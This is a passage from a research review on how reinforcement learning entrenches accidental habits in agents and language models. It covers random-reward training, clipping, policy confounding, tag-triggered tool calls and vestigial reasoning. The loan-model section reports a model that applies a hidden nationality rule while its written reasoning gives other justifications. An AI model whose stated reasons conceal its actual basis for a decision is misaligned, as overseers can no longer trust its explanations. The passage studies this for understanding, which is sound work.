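Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) find in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that GRPO preserves the ratio between equally correct solutions on average, but random sampling makes the ratio drift until only one or a few solutions remain. Reward-inaction behaves in much the same way. In their model, STaR, which retrains a model on its own correct solutions, makes any solution with an early lead displace the others completely. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, pulls equally good solutions towards equal shares.

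*Rate or Fate?* predicts that under GRPO, too, common correct solutions gain on rare ones, as long as the model still fails sometimes. Suppose a model produces a correct solution with humming 30% of the time, a correct one without humming 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Because the solution with humming appears three times as often, training raises its underlying score three times as much, and its lead grows. This resembles Skinner's feedback loop, except that it stops once the model no longer fails.

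The two models differ in how an update changes the probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that the probabilities of equally good solutions all grow by the same proportion, whereas *Rate or Fate?* gives each solution a separate score and updates that score. Neither quite matches a language model, whose solutions share most of their weights, so an update to one also affects the others.

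*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that, with several equally good actions and a bad one, the policy ends up at a single good action with probability 1. That would be too strong for two equally good actions and no bad one, since the log-odds under the ordinary policy gradient keep coming back from the extremes. A bad action does give some extra advantage to whichever good action is already more likely, while the agent still chooses the bad one. Over a training run of limited length, the practical difference may be small, because the log-odds spend so long at the extremes.

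### Habits that ride along

We assumed that humming was independent of success. But useful and useless actions often occur together, especially in a language model, which has learned whole styles of writing from its training text. Suppose a model checks its work in 20 of 100 attempts, and only those attempts succeed. It hums in 10 of those 20 but in only 8 of the other 80, because humming and checking belong to the same style.

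| | Succeeded | Failed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummed | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Did not hum | 10 | 72 | 12% |

Humming seems to raise the chance of success by 43 percentage points, but forcing the model to hum would not change that chance. The average training update now makes humming more likely. If training made every attempt the successful kind, and half of those attempts still included humming, the share of attempts with humming would rise from 18% to 50%.

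Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an opening phrase that contributed nothing to the only successful attempt still gets the full +2.65. Zhang describes the reverse case, in which one wrong tool call early in a long task causes dozens of correct actions after it to get the same penalty.

Success can also reinforce idle habits that share no style, because there are so many of them. If a model has ten unrelated idle habits, each present in a tenth of its attempts, the chance that a given successful attempt contains at least one is 65%. Longer attempts leave room for more habits, and when successes are rare, a few attempts determine which habits get a boost. Over many successes, the boosts to unrelated habits would mostly cancel out, as they did for humming. Superstitions are therefore most likely to start early in training on a hard task.

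Once the model always checks its work, humming no longer predicts success, so training stops favoring it. Training doesn't discourage it either, because attempts with and without humming earn the same reward. If every attempt at every problem succeeds, GRPO makes no further updates and the habit stays as it is. If some attempts still fail for other reasons, the habit drifts.

A habit that lowers reward does decline on average, but slowly if the agent nearly always performs it. If humming lowers the average reward by 0.05, the policy gradient lowers its log-odds by 0.05 × αp(1 − p) per attempt, ignoring luck. With α at 0.1, humming takes about 2,700 attempts to fall from 90% to 50%, and about 21,600 to fall from 99% to 50%. The decline from 99% is so slow because the agent learns that humming lowers reward only by comparing attempts with and without it, and it rarely tries silence.

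Developers sometimes add a penalty or bonus to training that also affects free habits. The penalty is for moving away from the starting model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* shows that under such a penalty, the policy gradient leaves equally good actions in the starting model's proportions. The penalty could therefore undo a habit that arose in training, but it would protect one that the model had from the start. The bonus is for varied behaviour. In the model of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, it pushes the agent towards choosing equally good options equally often, so an agent that rarely hummed would begin to hum more.

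### Simulated networks and the Invest game

In *Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks*, Burgos (2011) tested whether reward given regardless of behaviour can change what a simulated network does. He used a reinforcement mechanism that had reproduced ordinary conditioning in earlier simulations. In two networks with fully connected layers, such reward produced lasting changes in behaviour, so reward did not have to depend on a response to strengthen it. But these changes spread across the networks' whole repertoire. A third network, with partially connected layers, developed a more specific superstition.

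The fully connected networks therefore behaved unlike a pigeon with one favourite ritual. Burgos suggests that making responses suppress one another could also produce a specific habit. A softmax policy has this kind of competition built in, because its probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the combined probability of the others.

The best-known example from deep reinforcement learning is still the Invest game, where the programs learned to wait for their repayment in a far corner. Bontrager and colleagues report that the programs at first moved randomly, bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. But investing immediately lowers the score, so they learned to avoid the bankers, first the blue one, who repays after 90 ticks, then the red one, who repays after 60, and finally the green one, who repays after 30. They returned to the green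 banker regularly only after finding a way to predict the repayment.

So the delay did more harm than adding a pointless walk. The red banker turns seven points into 15 in 60 ticks. That profit of about 0.13 points per tick is twice the green banker's rate. The programs never learned to use him consistently, but they still averaged 69.6 points. Of six planning programs that could simulate the game before moving, one averaged 190 points and the others averaged fewer than 18.

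The walk to the corner looks more like a way of timing the delay than a superstition. Its length matched the delay, and all five programs chose a corner on the far right, whereas accidental habits should have been scattered around the board. An agent moving at random, one square per tick, is also typically only five or six squares from its starting point after 30 ticks, so it would seldom reach a corner 30 ticks away. The habit could still have begun nearer the banker and lengthened gradually, much as one of Skinner's pigeons went from turning its head to hopping. The choice between the top and bottom corners looks arbitrary under either explanation.

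Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board, the programs might have learned to use the slower bankers too, because a longer walk could have matched a longer delay. That experiment would be useful, but a longer walk could also arise by accident. A better test might be to display a countdown on the screen throughout training. Programs would then not need the walk to tell the time, but accidental reinforcement could still lead them to associate the reward with a corner.

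In another game, WaferThinMints, the trained program also seemed to use its location to help decide when eating was dangerous. Each mint earns a point until the player is full, and one more kills it. A gauge on the player shows how full it is, but Bontrager and colleagues could not tell whether the program understood the gauge. The program rushed to the room with the first mints and mostly stayed there.

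### When a routine hides its own mistakes

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain how an agent can learn to rely on its location instead of checking something it should check, a problem they call policy confounding. As the agent settles on one route, it stops encountering situations in which its shortcuts would fail, so a correlation created by its own behaviour looks like a general rule of the environment.

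They trained agents in three small grid worlds and then tested them in versions that forced them off their usual route.

| World | What the agent should check | The shortcut | The test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | A green or purple signal at the start, which shows the correct goal | Judge the goal from its current position | Ice moves the agent from one path to the other |
| Key2Door | Whether it has picked up the key | Assume that it has the key when near the door | The agent starts near the door without the key |
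| Diversion | Which row it is in | Ignore the row | A barrier forces it into the other row |

In the T-maze, the correct goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one −1, and each step −0.1. An agent that saw green always takes the upper path and an agent that saw purple always takes the lower one, so the agent can forget the signal and infer it from its position. Under this policy, reaching the green goal always brings +1. If an experimenter places the agent there, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by this kind of difference between what the agent observes while following its policy and what would happen after an intervention.

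The shortcut is a spurious correlation rather than a strict superstition, because choosing the correct goal does earn the reward. Relying on it is sensible while the agent keeps to its route. But the shortcut persists because the agent never tests it, just as a doctor who never withholds a useless drug can keep believing that it works. Suau and colleagues kept the rewards fixed within each world, so their results concern narrow experience, not the frequency of reward.

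They compared two learning methods in ten runs each. PPO, a policy-gradient method, learns only from what the current policy does. In all three worlds, its scores on the altered version rose early in training, as the agent learned enough to cope with the detour, then fell once it committed to one route. DQN, which learns the value of actions and stores past experience, continued to do well on both versions long after finding the best route.

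DQN seems to pass the test because it stores old experience. In the T-maze, when Suau and colleagues cut the store from 100,000 steps to the latest 10,000, DQN also began to fail, because recent, nearly identical trips had replaced the early exploration. Even with the small store, DQN avoided this failure if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time.

Other researchers have found similar dependence on routine in larger environments. Suau and colleagues cite agents that based their actions on a timer, their own posture or the sequence of moves they had just made, all of which would fail as guides after an unexpected change. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five studies with evidence of policy confounding. It also draws on a proposal to treat an action's advantage as a measure of its causal effect on reward, which would separate the action's effects from events that merely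 accompany it.

Random disturbances can prevent the problem by giving an agent more varied experience. When Suau and colleagues replaced 20% of PPO's actions in the T-maze with random ones, its score on the altered version no longer fell. The same kind of noise was not enough in Key2Door. The key lies near the start of the corridor, so an agent that takes occasional random actions will still usually have it when it reaches the door. To learn to check whether it has the key, the agent would have to begin some episodes near the door without it.

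## Language models rewarded at random

Skinner's pigeons got food whatever they did. The closest equivalent for a language model is to toss a coin after each answer and use the result as the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model built for mathematics. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 maths problems, rose from 49.4% to about 71%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to about 78.5%.

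Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something else, and researchers disagree about what. Any behaviour that became more common during this training did so even though the reward did not depend on it.

### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues trained their models with GRPO. Each model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 under one of five rules.

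| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward does not depend on the model's response. For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded responses that matched that answer. They suggest this helped because many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, and because an answer has to be complete and readable to match.

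Other model families mostly did not show these gains. Llama models, from Meta, and OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, usually showed little improvement or got worse when the reward had little to do with correctness. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss. The smaller maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, benefited from the coin toss, but more slowly.

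The large gain also partly reflects a low starting score. Before any reward training, Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, and the score rose to 68.8%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing a model a few worked examples, which requires no training. The model could evidently solve many of these problems already, and it took rather little to bring out that ability.

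### A habit the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It also wrote the output it expected from the code, often with surprising precision. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28% of the time when they didn't. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

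The code does seem to help this model. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Still, more frequent use of code can explain only part of the improvement. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Other habits probably contributed. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and rewarding them for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

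When correct answers were rewarded, the share of answers with code rose sharply at first, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Random reward can't produce this kind of correction. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Rewarding correct answers, the most common answers or even wrong answers reduced the coding. Random reward did not, so the model kept writing code even though this probably made it less accurate.

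### One reward in a thousand answers

Shao and colleagues also varied the share of answers they rewarded at random. Rates of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% each eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. When they rewarded no answers, nothing changed, as expected.

At the 0.1% reward rate, the model wrote 1,024 answers per batch, 16 for each of 64 problems, and on average one of them earned a reward. Only 1.6% of the groups of 16 contained any reward. In a group with one reward, the rewarded answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each.

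For this model, making free reward very sparse changed how fast the score rose but had little effect on the final score. In Skinner's pigeons, by contrast, food every minute established rituals much less well than food every 15 seconds. However, Shao and colleagues plot only one curve for each rate, and the scores fluctuated for a while before they climbed, so there is too little evidence to say which rate works fastest or whether the rarest reward would work every time.

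### How clipping could favour likely words

In their slides for *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues reject Skinner's feedback loop as an explanation for the extra code. Most answers contained code, so most of the rewards went to code, but most of the answers that GRPO penalized contained code too. The average push toward code is therefore zero, as in the humming example.

They suggest that the bias comes from clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. After writing a batch of answers, the model makes eight updates in a row from it. By the second update, the model has already changed a little since it wrote the answers. Clipping limits how far each token's probability can move on this ageing evidence, using the ratio

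ρ = current probability of the token / its probability when the model wrote the answer

With the limit set at 0.2, an update treats each token in one of three ways:

- When ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, a reward raises the token's probability and a penalty lowers it. If rewards are random, these pushes cancel on average.
- When ρ is above 1.2, a reward has no further effect but a penalty still lowers the probability, so the average push is downward.
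- When ρ is below 0.8, a penalty has no further effect but a reward still raises the probability, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore pulls straying tokens back. But it doesn't treat likely and unlikely tokens alike, as two examples from Shao and colleagues show.

| Probability when the model wrote the answer | Average push is downward above | Average push is upward below |
|---|---|---|
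| 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the likely token never reaches its ceiling, and any average push on it is upward. This holds for any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 83%. The unlikely token reaches its ceiling after gaining less than half a percentage point. When the model writes the next batch, the current probabilities become the new starting point and the process repeats. Over many batches, the model should increasingly write what it already tended to write.

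Some of the evidence fits the clipping explanation. During random-reward training, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Across repeated runs, scores improved consistently with clipping but did not improve on average without it, although a few runs without it happened to do very well. Two of the three methods for avoiding clipping also made only one-eighth as many updates, so runs using them may have stayed flat partly because they trained less.

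Shao and colleagues at first called this a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised version of February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that random reward can produce large gains without any real improvement in capability.

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea on a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the policy had favoured at the start, while the ordinary policy gradient showed no such preference. Because the choice did not affect the average reward and the task involved no language or mathematics, this is good evidence that the learning rule itself can amplify an existing preference. GRPO also scales rewards differently from the ordinary policy gradient, so the result does not show that clipping caused the drift.

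### Doubts about clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Scores sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping applied to at most 0.2% of tokens. Chen and colleagues calculate that the training update without clipping was at least 17 times as large as the correction clipping made to it, and conclude that clipping can't be causing the higher scores.

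Their experiment is more persuasive than their calculation, because comparing the size of the bias with that of the ordinary push doesn't settle the matter. Under random reward, the ordinary push points in a different direction each time, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. Even a bias 17 times smaller than the ordinary push could catch up after about 290 updates (17²), or 36 batches. The true bias may be far smaller still, because the calculation gives only an upper limit.

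The two teams agree that clipping makes the model more predictable. Chen and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve in either case. Concentrating probability on the most likely answers helps only if those answers are usually right. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its score fluctuated and hardly improved.

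It isn't clear why the experiments disagree. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt. They say Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues describe a default prompt that includes it. Oertell and colleagues' setup differed more. They trained on different problems, with a lower limit on answer length and a learning rate one fifth as large.

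Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random reward does less damage to stronger models. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. Before GRPO's final scaling, the correct answers together receive an average of n(G − n)/G less credit under random reward than under accurate reward. In a group of 16, that difference is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

But accurate reward would have given the correct answers exactly n(G − n)/G, so random reward leaves them with an average of zero, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, which Chen and colleagues also observed, but not why those scores go up.

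Their results weaken the claim that only Qwen models benefit from random rewards. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the training became unstable and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping.

### Remembered answers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test problems and that reward training helped it recall the answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

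Researchers tracked a model as it was trained with rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, the model grew more confident in the correct answers (their perplexity fell) but worse at predicting the full text (its perplexity rose). In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that Qwen2.5 had probably not seen, perplexity stayed high.

Yan and colleagues then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the trained model's accuracy. Recovery was high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in this pathway, they could raise or lower the score on problems the model had probably seen.

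This is good evidence that the model can retrieve answers from memory, but it probably overstates how much of the gain comes from retrieval. Yan and colleagues counted every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorized, including any it solved because it switched to code.

Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorized answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories, so familiarity clearly matters in some form. On a 2024 mathematics competition, random reward and wrong-answer reward each added about 10 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, every reward except correct-answer reward changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The contrast between the two years is large, though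 the exact figures mean little because each edition has only 30 questions.

The model learned to write code and recall answers before any reward training, so under either explanation, the random reward only brought out existing behaviour.

### The same coin toss at different stages of training

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random reward to find out what a model can almost do. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and gave each the same reward training on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorized the answers.

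A copy of the model trained on 34 billion tokens of text gained almost nothing, even when it was rewarded for correct answers. A copy trained on 3,896 billion tokens started with a score of 2.5%. Rewarding correct answers raised that score by 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. The developers then continued training on more carefully chosen text with more worked tasks. After only 5 billion tokens of this text, the starting score was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average.

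Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The effect also varied across twelve copies from this later stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three copies.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of the model, one from just before the text changed and one from just after, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each set of answers.

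| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from the same random rewards. In one run, it reached 80% by learning from answers written by the earlier copy, which scored 2.5%. Answers were rewarded at random, but their effect on the model depended on what it had already learned.

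The effect also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and ran the training 32 times. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random reward seems to improve a model's mathematics only when the model is doing something like mathematics during training.

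### Luck or existing tendency?

The behaviours that became more common under random reward were ones the models already favoured. In this respect, the models resemble pigeons that peck because food is coming more than pigeons that each repeat whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived.

Two of these studies ran tests close to those that Timberlake and Lucas ran on pigeons. Mao and colleagues changed the learner's tendencies before the free reward began, and the results changed greatly. Shao and colleagues withheld reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score. They also report this test for correct-answer reward, but not for coin-toss reward, where it would have been most informative.

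However, random drift would also favour common habits. If the share of answers with code drifted from 65% with no average trend, it would reach 95.6% before falling to zero in about 68% of runs (65/95.6). One run in which code takes over is therefore weak evidence of anything except drift. Eight such runs in a row would be more convincing, because drift alone would produce them only about 5% of the time.

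So, as with the pigeons, it matters whether repeated runs agree.

| Study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Consistent gains | Scattered results, no gain on average |
| Oertell and colleagues | One run improved, another got worse | Flat, using two other learning methods |
| Chen and colleagues | Some runs got worse | Runs often improved |

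Only Shao and colleagues' clipped runs were as consistent with one another as Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons were. In other runs, including Mao and colleagues' on OLMo, the same model with the same rule could improve greatly or not at all. Earlier training probably determines which behaviours can grow, and chance probably has a large effect on whether they do in a particular run. Researchers still dispute how much the learning rule contributes.

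Whether the coding counts as a superstition depends on whether one considers the training reward or test performance. A coin toss set the training reward, so code had no effect on it and ΔP was zero by design. On the test, writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B and apparently hurt Qwen2.5-7B, a difference the random reward did not reflect.

Test scores are also a poor way to detect superstitions, because two runs with the same score may have produced different habits. Tracking a stock opening phrase that has no effect on accuracy would reveal more. If the phrase began in a tenth of the answers and became standard in about a tenth of the runs, that would suggest it spread by luck. If it faded in nearly all of them, that would suggest the learning rule favours whatever is already common.

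## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

Rewarding only correct answers is more selective than rewarding answers by coin toss, but every attempt that reaches the correct answer still gets the same reward, even if it included a pointless web search or several paragraphs of unnecessary reasoning. Researchers have looked for both in models trained this way.

### A tag that set off web searches

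In their tagging experiment, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web-search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which a search usually helps answer, and 500 hard maths problems, which suit the interpreter. They added an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind and none to the other. A correct final answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each question. Training lasted 30 steps, or about two passes through the questions.

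They then gave the model maths problems in pairs, identical except that one copy carried the tag. Searching the web doesn't help with these problems. The table shows how often the model searched anyway after being trained with one of three tags on the factual questions.

| Tag | Hard maths, with and without the tag | School maths, with and without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web index | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
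| The word "REFERENCE" in brackets | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| An instruction on how to mark the final answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest rise was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the problems, tagged or not. After the same training without tags, it searched on at most 3.9%.

The searches sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. With the web-index label, the model solved 83.0% of tagged school problems and 84.4% of untagged ones, so a test that counted only correct answers would not have revealed the habit. The answer-marking instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% on untagged problems to 81.6% on tagged ones. The model searched on only 9.5% of problems, which is too few to explain an 11.8-point drop, so this tag must have interfered in some other way too.

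This habit comes from a learned false cue, not chance reinforcement. The problem was that training gave a single score for the answer, so a model that searched because it saw the tag would have earned exactly as much as one that searched because it saw a factual question. Reward was not especially rare, since the model answered 45% of factual questions correctly at the start and about 75% by the end.

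### Why the tag worked for one tool only

The same design did not produce a Python habit. Yang and colleagues added code-like tags, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the maths problems and then tested the models on tagged factual questions. The tags raised Python use by at most 1.4 points more than in models trained without tags.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the model learned. Its factual accuracy rose steadily, while its accuracy on the hard maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Searching improved the model's answers, so training reinforced both searching and the tag that accompanied it. Using Python apparently brought no such improvement, so training did not reinforce the tag along with it. This explanation is plausible, but with only two tools, any other difference between searching and programming could be responsible.

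They also swapped the tags, putting code-like tags on the factual questions and search-like tags on the maths problems. Every tagged factual question still called for a search, and the model again learned to search well, but the code-like tags increased searching on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. The search-like tags did not create a Python habit either. A perfect correlation in training was therefore not enough to create a habit. The tag also had to look related to searching, so the model's existing tendencies limited what reward could teach it, as they did with the pigeons.

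The correlation also had to be strong. Using the answer-marking instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual.

| Share of tagged questions that were factual | Extra searches on hard maths, in points | Extra searches on school maths, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
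| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect seems to vanish between 80% and 70%. The table covers one tag and one training run per row, so the threshold could easily differ for other tags or runs.

Cues like this could still arise by chance in ordinary training data. If half the questions are factual, a phrase that appears in ten questions has a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least eight factual ones. For a phrase that appears in 20 questions, the chance that at least 80% are factual is only 0.6%. A large data set contains thousands of rare phrases, so some will reach 80% by accident. But the experimenters' tag appeared on hundreds of questions, and nobody has shown that a model would learn the habit from ten.

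### Charging for needless calls

Yang and colleagues could remove the habit by adding feedback on each tool call. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged from the question, the tool and the agent's input whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, so two cancelled the reward for a correct answer. Necessary calls received no bonus, to avoid rewarding the agent for making more of them.

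With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of tagged maths problems. Its accuracy on tagged school problems was about 92% for all three tags, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty.

It isn't clear why the penalty worked so well. Training included no tagged maths problems, so the judge never evaluated the fault that the penalty removed, and the penalty must have acted indirectly. It may have made searching depend more on the question and less on the tag, or made the model less likely to search on any question. Yang and colleagues report this part of the experiment only on maths problems, where a model that never searched would do just as well. The penalised model's search rate and accuracy on factual questions would distinguish the two explanations.

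### How reasoning could outlive its use

Written reasoning might persist for much the same reason as a harmless search. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay from April 2025, makes this argument with a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The hidden rule is to approve Canadians and reject Americans. At first, the model approves some Canadians by chance, and training strengthens whatever reasoning came before those approvals. Meanwhile, the model learns to go straight from nationality to decision. Once it can do this, attempts that skip the reasoning earn as much reward as attempts that use it. Training then neither strengthens nor weakens the reasoning, so whatever is left of it persists.

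This is the kind of habit that accompanies success without lowering the reward, so the essay's author recommends asking why a piece of reasoning went with high reward, instead of how it helps. The argument also covers tasks that a model can't solve in one step. The author suggests that a model might be able to do a 20-line proof in four steps and still write out all 20 lines.

*Do models say what they learn?* describes the experiment behind the example. Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on invented applicants, half of them Canadian on average. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, barely more than the 42.8% before training. Most of these mentions came when it was restating the application.

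The researchers repeated the training with other hidden rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or income. Training usually made a model cite the relevant attribute more often if the untrained model tended to be right when it did so, and less often if it tended to be wrong. One rule approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. A model that mentioned income would normally have drawn the opposite conclusion, so it had to learn to dismiss both surpluses and deficits as too small to matter. This supports the essay's claim that training strengthens whatever accompanies correct answers, although the changes were modest and the researchers considered this part of the work preliminary.

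The experiment is a less pure case of outcome reward than the essay suggests. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, but putting the reasoning between the required markers also earned half a point. The reward therefore directly encouraged keeping a reasoning section, whatever it contained. The settings also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would help preserve its usual way of writing.

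### Did the loan model still need its reasoning?

Without its reasoning, the model's accuracy fell to 73.6% or 81.3%, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial.

Another test suggests otherwise. The researchers took 1,200 answers in which the reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the original reasoning. If the model had decided directly from the prompt, nearly every recommendation should have changed.

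| What the researchers did after switching nationality | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Kept all the reasoning and asked for a recommendation | About 85% |
| Kept it but let the model continue reasoning | 75% |
| Deleted the second half and let the model continue | About 37% |

When the reasoning and the applicant's nationality supported opposite decisions, the model usually followed the reasoning. This makes sense because the reasoning already contained the decision, though it didn't give the real reason for it. For example, the model described a yearly deficit of $1,090 as a minor concern for one Canadian applicant but as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

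The model was therefore still using its reasoning, since changing the reasoning would have changed the answer. But it may not have needed to. A commenter on *Do models say what they learn?* suggested that the model had already decided before it began to write, and later read the decision from its written excuses because that was easy. If so, longer or more varied training should make the model rely on them less. The commenter also proposed swapping reasoning between applicants during training, which would reward the model for ignoring it. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

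Both tests put the model in a situation it had not seen in training, either with no reasoning or with reasoning that contradicted the application. The drop to 73.6% is therefore weak evidence that the task requires reasoning, and the 85% is weak evidence that the model could not learn to do the task without reasoning. A fairer test would be to train another copy to answer immediately from the start and compare the final scores.

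### Forty tasks with and without reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran that comparison on different tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzles and exercises, including geometry, small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers, and rewarded only the final answer.

First they measured how much the reasoning mattered to each trained model. They cut it off after k tokens, forced an answer, and noted the probability pₖ of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning of T tokens. The score is

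importance = average over k of D(pₖ, p_T)

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means that the model was about as likely to give its final answer at nearly every cut as it was at the end.

During training, this score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It tended to stay low on tasks where it started low. Yu and colleagues take a score near zero as a sign that the model's answer is settled before it begins to reason. The score alone can't establish this, because a model that needed only its first few sentences of reasoning but went on for another page would also score close to zero.

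Yu and colleagues ran a more informative test by training separate copies of the models to answer directly, without reasoning. They also had another model try to work out the answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question. On tasks where the reasoning scored below 0.15 on both measures, the models that reasoned were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where it scored high on either measure, they were 18 points more accurate. Outcome reward had therefore left some models writing reasoning that didn't help them, while others depended on theirs.

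However, not all the idle reasoning was vestigial. The reasoning may once have been useful where the score started high and fell, as assumed in the essay. But if the score started near zero, the reasoning had probably never helped, and the model may have kept writing it simply because it was prompted to.

A model's reasoning can also be useless on tasks where better reasoning would help. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero and first trained the model to imitate worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini. They then trained it with outcome reward as before. Without the examples, importance was 0.05 and accuracy was about 30%. Importance rose to about 0.4 after 64 examples, and accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63% with enough examples. Outcome reward alone had not achieved this because the original model seldom or never produced good reasoning for it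 to strengthen.

Adding the importance score to the reward raised the score without reducing accuracy. But a model could also raise its score by putting off its decision until the last sentence, which would make the reasoning matter more to the answer without making the answer any better.

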